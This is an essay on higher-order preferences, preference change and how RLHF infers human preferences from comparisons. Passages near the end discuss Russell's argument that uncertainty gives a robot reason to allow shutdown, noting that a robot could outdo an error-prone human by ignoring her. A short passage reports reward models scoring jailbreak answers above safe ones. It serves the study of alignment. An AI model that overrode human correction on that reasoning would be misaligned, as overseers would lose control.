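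Sen's best example of acting on a commitment is in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are in the window seat of a plane, enjoying the sun, when your neighbour asks you to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. You think the game is a waste of time, but you lower the shade. You do it because you follow a rule about letting other people get on with their lives, not because you now want him to play. Sen thinks it would be a mistake to redescribe every such rule as a goal. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish.

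In *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), Pettit answers that you have formed a new goal for the occasion, to oblige your neighbour. He suggests that Sen overlooked this because Sen thought of goals as a standing, organised system. On that assumption, anything a person does for a reason outside the system will seem to serve none of her goals.

Cudd presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the motive for a committed act comes from outside the person, the act doesn't express her agency, but if it comes from within, it hasn't displaced her goals. Cudd's solution is that some commitments are tacit and regulate what people do without their awareness. Someone who joins the back of a queue, for instance, may never have considered pushing in. This solution fits such habits better than it fits the passenger, who has heard the request and thought about it.

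Pauer-Studer defends Sen by reading him less literally. On this reading, if a friend persuades you to give up sweets and take up jogging, you see good reasons for jogging and make it your own goal, rather than simply taking over his. This removes the paradox but concedes most of what Pettit wanted, since you are again pursuing your own goals.

Hans Bernhard Schmid keeps closer to Sen's words. In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, the journal symposium that Peter and Schmid (2005) introduced, he argues that some goals are shared and don't reduce to individuals' separate goals. Two people carrying a piano upstairs are trying to get it there together, which neither could do alone. On this account, Anderson's "we" would have goals to pursue. But the account doesn't help with the passenger and his neighbour, who aren't doing anything together.

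Pettit therefore seems right that the passenger has some goal of his own, if only to be polite. Sen has to give up the claim that committed people act without one. But Pettit's defence makes self-goal choice true of nearly everything people do on purpose, because any reason a person acts on can supply a goal for the occasion. Economists use the assumption of self-goal choice to predict that people won't take other people's goals into account unless doing so helps with their own. If lowering the shade for a stranger counts as pursuing one's own goals, the assumption no longer supports that prediction.

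## Preferences about one's own preferences

Owen would rather smoke a cigarette after dinner than not, and he nearly always does, but he wishes he didn't want to. This wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. On one account of good choice, Owen chooses well when he acts on a preference he wants to have, so he goes wrong when he smokes. The account may appeal to people who doubt that there are facts about what is worth wanting, because it criticises Owen only by his own standards.

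Sen sketched a version of this idea in *Rational Fools*. Suppose Owen can smoke in the living room, smoke on the cold balcony or not smoke. He ranks the living room first and not smoking last. If he worried about his daughter's asthma but not about his own lungs, he would put the balcony first and the living room last. If he worried about both, he would put not smoking first. Owen can also rank these three sets of preferences. He would most like to have the preferences that reflect both worries, then those that reflect only the worry about his daughter, and last the ones he has now. Sen called this a meta-ranking. It shows both which preferences Owen considers ideal and which he would rather have if he fell short of that ideal.

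Sen used meta-rankings mainly to describe moral views, but he noted that they could also express a political ideology or the interests of a class. Whether Owen should follow his meta-ranking may therefore depend on the standard he used to make it.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) used higher-order desires to explain what it is to have free will. He defined a person's will as the desire that actually moves him to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and it is a "second-order volition" when the person wants the first-order desire to be his will.

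A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly lock it away before the craving starts. Owen's wish is about his will, since he wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on.

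Frankfurt then compares three addicts, each with a craving too strong to resist. The unwilling addict fights the craving and always loses. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to, but he sides with the desire not to, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The "wanton" addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which wins. He may still be good at working out where to buy his next dose, so he can have all the instrumental rationality that economists require. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so, since he has made this will his own.

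Frankfurt was writing about freedom and what makes someone a person, not about choosing well. He accepts that people can form second-order volitions without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Anyone who turns his theory into a standard of good choice has to say that the willing smoker is choosing well even though smoking is ruining his lungs. Some would accept this, as Harsanyi did for an addict who had carefully considered the facts, but Frankfurt's willing addict need not have considered them.

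### Ranking a preference like any other fact

In 1974 Richard Jeffrey published *Preference among Preferences*, which he later revised for the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. In his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, which describe ways the world might be. "Owen prefers abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, just as "Owen smokes" is, so Owen can rank it too. If S stands for smoking and A for abstaining, Owen's preferences are:

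S ≻ A, but (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

There is no contradiction here, because the two parts compare different things. Suppose that Owen gives the four possible combinations of preference and action these utilities:

| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | 4 | 1 |
| He prefers abstaining | 0 | 10 |

Suppose also that he expects to act on whichever preference he has nine times out of ten. Preferring to abstain is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to him, and preferring to smoke is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. He would rather prefer to abstain. But tonight he is 99% sure that he prefers smoking. On Jeffrey's method, this makes smoking worth about 4 and abstaining only 1.75, so he does prefer smoking. (Abstaining is worth a little more than 1 because it would be some evidence that he had lost the craving.)

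Owen has his second-order preference only because he cares about more than whether he smokes. If smoking were worth 4 to him and abstaining 1 whatever he preferred, a preference for smoking would still be worth 3.7, but a preference for abstaining would be worth only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. He would want to keep his preference for smoking because it would get him what he wanted. The table therefore describes a man who expects to be better off without his craving. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also disowns his craving, which the numbers don't represent.

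The idea of having preferences about one's own preferences is at least coherent. *A logic of higher-order preferences* (Jiang and Naumov, 2024) sets out a formal logic for it, in which a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a statement is valid.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. An unwilling addict who craves his high but hates craving it desires the high without valuing it. He may also value a sober evening that doesn't appeal to him, because he wishes it did. Lewis added that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible, so his theory also corrects for ignorance.

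Frankfurt's doctor looks like a counterexample to Lewis's account of valuing, because he desires to desire the drug but doesn't value it. Lewis could answer that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake.

### Why should the higher order win?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. Owen wants to smoke, wants to abstain, and wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. This second-order desire only increases "the number of contenders". Owen might not care whether it prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about his second-order desires. If he does care, that seems to require a third-order desire, which raises the same problem.

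Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, and there are no further questions to ask about it. Watson replies that if being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, the desire gets its special status from the commitment rather than from the higher order. People can also commit themselves to a course of action without considering their desires.

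In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked her arithmetic and is satisfied with it can stop without being arbitrary. But the comparison seems to help Watson more than Frankfurt. The person checking the sum can reasonably stop because she has good grounds for thinking the answer is right, and whether it is right doesn't depend on her stopping. Owen's commitment would need a similarly independent standard.

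Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. Owen thinks about his lungs and his daughter's asthma and judges that he shouldn't smoke, so he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. This second-order volition results from what he values and has no authority beyond the reasons behind it.

On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends he would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. They can differ from his desires in two ways. He may want something more strongly than he values it, as Owen probably does with his after-dinner cigarette, or he may want something he doesn't value at all. Watson's example of the second is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a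 small benefit that other considerations outweigh.

Watson also warns that some desires that sound like values are only the effects of upbringing. A person brought up to think divorce wicked may still be reluctant to divorce after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. A second-order desire could also be only an effect of upbringing. If Owen wants to be rid of his craving only because his parents taught him that all pleasure is shameful, he may also want to be rid of his wish to see his friends.

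### When reflection is wrong

Nomy Arpaly's cases are a problem for the views of both Frankfurt and Watson. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), she describes Emily, who has concluded after careful thought that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and sad. The work doesn't use her talents and demands others she lacks, and the people who thrive on it are nothing like her. She notices all this but doesn't consider it when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse, and she thinks she is being weak and irrational.

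Arpaly argues that Emily is more rational in quitting than she would be in staying, because her feelings respond to good reasons that her considered judgement has missed. Emily presumably wishes she enjoyed chemistry, so the view that people should act on the preferences they want to have implies that she should stay. Watson's theory seems to imply the same, because in a cool moment Emily would say that her doctorate was part of a good life.

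Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to make a similar point about morality. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but believes that he is stealing and that a better boy would turn Jim in. If Huck could choose his preferences, he might well choose worse ones.

A defender could say that Emily hasn't reflected properly and would stop wishing she liked chemistry if she knew all the facts. That is probably true, but it gives up much of what made the account distinctive, because her second-order preference would then need correcting before it could guide her, just as her first-order ones do. Second-order preferences still have some value as evidence, since people who regret a craving for years, as Owen does, are usually right to regret it.

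### Can Owen reason himself out of it?

If Owen's second-order preference is sound, he might hope to reason from it to a new first-order preference, as people reason from old beliefs to new ones. In *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006), Broome asks whether this is possible. When someone believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, she can conclude that the match is off, and in drawing that conclusion she comes to believe it. But if she concludes that she ought to prefer X to Y, she has only formed a belief about her preferences. She may still prefer Y, and she usually can't change that by deciding to.

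This is Owen's situation every evening. From "I would rather not want this" he can conclude that he should buy nicotine patches or give away his ashtrays. He has then reasoned about what to do, but the patches still have to reduce his desire to smoke. He may do better to think about cigarettes than about his preferences. If he remembers his daughter's last asthma attack, smoking in the living room may at once seem less attractive. This thought is about the considerations that Watson puts first, and Owen can have it without any second-order preference.

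### Which Paul should judge?

Owen craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't. One pill might remove his craving, and another might remove his objection to it, making him a willing smoker. With either pill, he would then have the preferences he wants to have. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, anyone comparing the pills must decide whether to judge them by the preferences he has now or by those he would have afterwards.

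In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that neither choice is acceptable. He criticizes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who proposed informed, self-regarding preferences as a public standard of welfare. Arneson thought this standard would follow each person's own view of her good and that the state could apply it without endorsing any particular way of life.

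Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank circumstances while a person's values stay the same, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of circumstances and values. He thinks a preference theory has to use extended preferences, because people care a great deal about what they value. Loving someone includes wanting to go on loving them. A person who didn't care what she valued, or who preferred whatever values were easiest to satisfy, couldn't be committed to a friend or a cause.

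Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker. Business school would also give him a banker's preferences, and he would no longer see any value in art. Voorhoeve uses gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, to measure how far each life satisfies Paul's extended preferences, from 0 for the worst combination of life and preferences to 1 for the best. With his present preferences, Paul gives 0.8 to being a struggling artist who loves art and 0.3 to being a successful banker who loves banking. As a banker, he would give the banker's life 1.

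If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, as Parfit recommended for an evening with *King Lear*, the artist's life scores 0.8 and the banker's scores 1. Business school is then better for Paul, even though he now thinks it would be a disaster. This method also implies that money to help him keep up his art is worth less to him than money to make him easier to satisfy.

Suppose instead that we judge both lives by his present preferences. Business school is then bad for him, as he thinks. But if his preferences change anyway, perhaps through new friends or just with age, we would have to say that he is badly off even as a contented banker. Turning him back into an artist would count as a benefit, though the idea would horrify him.

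Averaging a person's preferences over time doesn't help much. If Paul is an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, an average weighted by time gives his preferences as an artist three times the weight of his preferences as a banker. Evening classes in art appreciation might then improve his welfare while he is a banker, even though he sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated Paul, so we can't dismiss the banker's preferences as adaptive. Not every change of taste raises the problem. If a woman who wants only pleasure comes to prefer steak to fish, she can still compare all her possible dinners, before and after the change, by how much she would enjoy them.

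Some welfare economists have hoped to avoid such conflicts by arguing that everyone must have the same extended preferences. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) replies that they confuse what causes a preference with what it is about. Paul's training may cause him to rank art above banking. Adding "with a banker's training" to the description of the banker's life doesn't change the training Paul has when he ranks that life.

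Voorhoeve suggests a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and success in one's main projects. He also includes whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that a common list ignores what each person cares about most. He answers that no preference measure can fully respect people's views of their own good either, so a list may respect those views as far as is possible. This seems too strong, because many people never change as Paul does, and for them a preference measure could follow their own views more closely than any list.

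### A machine for contentment

Judging a change in preferences by the new preferences would favor even a change that makes people want whatever happens. *The Desire Machine* describes a device that alters people's brains in this way. Nothing frustrates them any more, and they sink into lethargy because they see no reason to change anything, yet all their new desires are satisfied. Judging by the old desires would rule out using the device, but it would also count against growing up, since adults do little to satisfy the desires they had at five.

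Appealing to higher-order preferences doesn't solve the problem of the machine that makes its users want everything that happens. Hardly anyone wants to have such desires now, but the machine could change that too, and its users would then endorse their desires as wholeheartedly as Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his addiction. *The Desire Machine* treats agreement between desires and higher-order desires as one of several tests of coherence, and concludes that such tests are too easy to pass, since even someone with no desires would pass them.

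The proposed solution gives a satisfied desire more weight the more "fitting" it is, meaning the more its object is worth desiring. People who leave the machine want existing injustices to continue, and on this view getting what they want does little or nothing for them. This gives the right answer about the machine and, if nicotine isn't worth wanting, about Owen's second pill. But it relies on a standard outside the person's own desires, which the theory of higher-order preferences was supposed to avoid.

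### An experiment with ideal preferences

Companies that recommend articles and videos learn mostly from people's clicks, which are closer to Owen's craving than to his wish to be rid of it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an algorithm follows the preferences people would like to have.

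They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that could predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation for one of the ten articles, chosen to match their predicted actual preferences, to match their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. Participants could say whether they would choose the recommended article over a random one, but everyone had to read the recommended one.

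Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues then compared the two kinds with each other, using the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
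| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences were statistically significant but modest. If the two groups were about the same size, the test results imply differences of a little over a third of a standard deviation for feeling better off, about a quarter for enjoyment, and about a tenth for using the service again and for paying.

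The comparison may also be biased toward ideal preferences. When the researchers checked their models on the people in the training study, the article picked for ideal preferences scored nearly 15 points out of 100 higher than the other on how much people would ideally want to read it. The article picked for actual preferences scored only about 4 points higher on how much people actually wanted to read it. A company with years of data on someone's clicks could probably find articles that tempted her much more.

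Someone who believes that well-being is pleasure could point out that people enjoyed the actual-preference articles more. The participants themselves judged the ideal ones better, but that judgement may not be independent evidence. A person who thinks she ought to read about personal finance rather than a celebrity's paternity scandal will probably also say that the finance article did her more good, whether or not she ever uses the advice.

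One result suggests that reading an article can change what people want to read. Some participants had to read a recommended article they would not have chosen. Among them, those given an ideal-preference article said they were more likely to read similar ones in future, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they measured only what people said they would do.

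## How AI systems learn human preferences and what the method assumes

Khambatta's team trained their recommendation models on ratings of news articles. Companies that train chatbots usually collect a simpler kind of judgment by asking raters which of two answers to the same question is better. They train a reward model on many such comparisons, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

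Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind such methods "preferentist". They describe it as a cluster of four theses:

- People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
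- To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To be aligned with several people, an AI system should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Someone can accept one thesis and reject the others. An economist might use the first to predict what people will buy and still deny that a machine should give them whatever they prefer. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise all four, think most approaches to alignment assume at least two. RLHF relies on the first to infer a reward function from people's choices, and on the third or fourth to justify maximising it.

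### Russell's uncertain machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it work out how to achieve it. Russell thinks that they will almost never state the objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with the wrong objective would try to stop people from interfering. He instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

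Uncertainty about what people want gives the machine a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out Nadia's old newspapers. It assigns a 60% chance to her liking this, which has a utility of 10, and a 40% chance to her hating it, which has a utility of −10. Going ahead has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the robot first gives Nadia a chance to switch it off, she will do so if and only if she would hate the result, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that was certain she would like it would gain nothing by waiting.

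This assumes that Nadia knows what she prefers and acts on it. If she would make the wrong decision more than 40% of the time, the robot could satisfy her preferences better by ignoring her. Whether it should defer to her therefore depends on how reliably her behaviour expresses her preferences, which it has to estimate from that same behaviour. Russell regards several other problems as open, including malicious preferences and preferences that change.

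### From comparisons to scores

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the usual training process as collecting comparisons, fitting scores to them, and then training the chatbot to raise its expected score.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, A and B, to a question about back pain, and 73 of them choose A. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

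P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap that fits these raters is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1.

In practice a computer finds this gap by minimizing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Over all 100 comparisons, the total is 69.3 for a gap of 0, 58.3 for a gap of 1 and 66.7 for a gap of 2. The total is higher for a gap of 2 than for a gap of 1 because the larger gap gives too low a probability to the 27 choices of B. A real reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a score. Developers adjust the network to reduce the same penalty over many thousands of comparisons, and it can then score answers that nobody has rated.

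The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a question doesn't change any predicted choice. The two answers about back pain could score 3 and 2, or −7 and −8, so the scores don't show whether either answer is good.

The model can also be wrong about how preferences between different pairs are related. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each pair's scores differ by 1, so A and C must differ by 2 and the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three results, and the fitted scores are a compromise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number captures what people prefer and that it doesn't matter who the rater is, and says that real data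 often violate them.

In the last step, developers train the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. They maximise

average score − λ × (distance from the original chatbot)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave answers A and B equally often. With a score gap of 1, the best odds of A to B are e^(1/λ) to 1. If λ is 1, the trained chatbot gives answer A 73% of the time, matching the raters. If λ is 0.2, the odds are about 148 to 1, and the answer that 27 raters preferred almost disappears.

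### How widely developers use comparisons

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what alignment researchers mean by "values". They started from four influential papers on training AI with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 of the most cited that focused on aligning AI with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. In 91%, the researchers didn't identify whose values they meant.

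The search began with papers about human feedback, so it was bound to find many that relied on preferences and utility. The figures therefore describe that influential line of research, not all work on alignment. They also involve some judgement, since the two annotators who read each paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Even so, a striking number of papers on aligning AI with human values don't explain what values are.

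RLHF is still the standard way to align the most advanced models, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself to make the answers raters chose more likely and the answers they rejected less likely. This method still requires comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes both methods and calls pairwise preference data central to the training of modern language models. Smart and colleagues found that another AI model, rather than a person, increasingly makes the comparisons.

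Developers can sometimes do without comparisons, for instance by rewarding a coding system whenever its program passes a set of tests. But such tests don't distinguish a clean solution from a clumsy one that also passes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore groups a coding system's attempts by outcome, compares the attempts within each group in pairs, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to those comparisons.

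A rater's choice may not express a preference of her own. A company may tell her to pick the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. She then judges the answers by that one standard, and she may have no use for either of them herself. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that companies differ greatly in whom they choose as raters, what they tell them to assess and how they handle disagreement, and that they often give no reasons for these decisions.

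*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters pick an answer without preferring either one. If raters split evenly, they may think the answers equally good or have no view, or half may love the answer that the other half hate. Some may have a preferential gap, like the woman who couldn't rank her Fabergé egg against her wedding album. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers the same score in all these cases.

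### What choices can't show about preferences

These difficulties remain even with a single rater who has clear preferences, because her choices also depend on how reliably she picks what she prefers. Researchers usually represent this with the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × its expected utility). When β, the "rationality parameter", is 0, she chooses at random, and as it grows she chooses the best option more reliably. With two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with β × (U(A) − U(B)) as the score gap.

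Suppose a rater chooses A over B 88% of the time. The score gap is then 2, but many combinations of β and utility produce that number:

| How she chooses | β | U(A) − U(B) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Carefully | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Systematically wrongly | −1 | −2 | 2 |

In the last row, she prefers B but usually picks the option she likes less. The standard model rules this out by requiring β to be positive, but nothing in her choices justifies that requirement.

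Although utility has no natural unit, the difference between noisy and careful choice matters when a person chooses more carefully in some cases than in others. Suppose a rater picks the better of two jokes 88% of the time but the better of two legal answers only 62% of the time. The score gaps are 2 and 0.5. If β is the same in both cases, she cares four times as much about the jokes. More likely, legal answers are hard to judge. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that developers usually treat β as one fixed number, and proposes letting it vary with the context. Someone would then have to decide in which contexts raters are less reliable.

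Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a model in which the score gap equals

attention × (difference in reward) + default

where the default is a tendency to choose one answer whatever its quality, such as a habit of picking the longer one. A score gap of 2 could mean that A is better by 2 and the rater paid full attention (1 × 2 + 0). It could also mean that A is worse by 1 but much longer (1 × −1 + 3). The paper proves that some set of defaults makes any rewards whatever fit the data perfectly, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind can't recover the true ones.

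Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They explain behaviour with a pair consisting of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if we could predict everything a person would ever do, many such pairs would fit. Take Owen, who smokes every evening and wishes he didn't want to. All of these explanations fit his behaviour:

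- He wants to be healthy, but his craving often defeats him.
- He wants nothing, and just behaves as he does.
- He wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he then does.
- He wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks the option he likes least.

Owen could tell us that the first explanation is right, but his statement is also behaviour, and the other explanations can account for it too.

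Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Owen's behaviour. The last three contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be, while the sensible one also has to describe his craving and his concern for his health separately. Reversing both what Owen wants and how he pursues it also turns the sensible explanation into its opposite, and makes the program hardly any longer.

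"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Nobody seriously believes that Owen always does what he likes least, and in most everyday cases a developer can safely assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. But this assumption doesn't settle whether Owen's smoking shows what he wants or is a mistake, and a machine meant to help him has to distinguish the two.

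Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine should assume people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. It would then explain many errors as the result of shortcuts, and give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. This excludes the perverse Owen, because being short of time would not make someone reliably choose the worst option. The proposal is reasonable, but it is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It could also mislead the machine in a case like that of Emily, whose long deliberation about her chemistry doctorate was less rational than her impulse to quit.

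Other researchers add information from outside the comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), for example, uses payments. Suppose our rater chooses A over B 88% of the time, but only half the time when B comes with £5. The £5 cancels a score gap of 2, so A is worth £5 more to her than B, and β is 0.4 per pound. The payment makes it possible to separate the noise in her choices from the strength of her preference, provided that she prefers more money to less and is as careful about money as about everything else.

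Economists have the same problem when they infer people's aims from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her rewards up to a constant. Results like this assume a particular account of how people plan, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The survey also notes that economists can sometimes predict reliably what people would do under a new policy without knowing their rewards, but a machine whose objective is to satisfy people's preferences needs to know what those preferences are.

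### A mild majority and an intense minority

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people without telling the reward model who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

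Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if all users choose the answer they prefer, 80% of the comparisons favor the answer that omits the grants. The reward model then scores that answer about 1.4 higher, and the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

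Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Every win counts the same, no matter how much the rater cares. The researchers think catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more. Raters who know how the system works may also have a reason to misreport what they prefer.

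The standard a rater uses can be hidden context too. The same researchers trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested these models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of the prompts. A model trained on both kinds of comparison did so for 25%, apparently because harmful answers often look helpful.

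The researchers then trained a model to output a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when the standards conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, the figure fell to 13%. This model was about two percentage points worse than the ordinary one at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions.

If people choose noisily, their choices do contain some information about how much they care, because people with weak preferences choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show that this helps only up to a point. Suppose everyone follows the Boltzmann model with β = 10, and that there are two groups of users:

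| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30% | 1 | 0 | almost always |
| Majority | 70% | 0 | 0.1 | 27% |

B wins 51% of all comparisons, so it gets the higher score, although A's average utility is 0.30 and B's is 0.07. The minority care ten times as much as the majority, but the most they can do to raise A's score is choose it every time.

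Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by "distortion", the best average utility a method could have achieved divided by the average utility it did achieve. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 5 when β is 10, however many users there are. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in comparisons. RLHF can do much worse. When the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

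The researchers constructed these cases to be as bad as possible. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a more ordinary example. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and used separate ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, meaning that the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Their method, which can serve different mixtures to different groups, reduced this distortion to 1.08.

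This kind of personalisation would also help with the Pell Grants, if the chatbot knew which students needed them. It doesn't help when one decision affects everybody, such as the choice of a rule for allocating donated kidneys. For such cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each person's utilities separately and then choosing openly how to combine them, for example by maximising the total while limiting the harm to any person or group.

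Averaging different people's utilities requires a common scale, which preference rankings don't provide. Gölz and colleagues get one by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If β can vary, the comparisons in the table could also arise because the minority prefer A by only 0.1 but choose very consistently, with a β of 100. They would still choose A almost every time, but A's average utility would be 0.03 against 0.07 for B, and RLHF would be right to favour B. A developer who wants to give more weight to a minority with intense preferences therefore needs other evidence of how much they care or how much is at stake for them, such as whether they could afford college without the grant.

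## When satisfying users' preferences harms them or changes them

A system that perfectly predicted what users would choose and gave it to them might still do them little good. Several research teams have compared people's choices with other evidence, such as how happy they expect to be, how they feel after a month without a product, and what they say they want. The choices often conflict with this other evidence. If a choice misrepresents what someone wants, a preference theorist can blame the measurement. The theory itself is challenged only if getting what they really want makes people worse off.

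### Choosing less happiness

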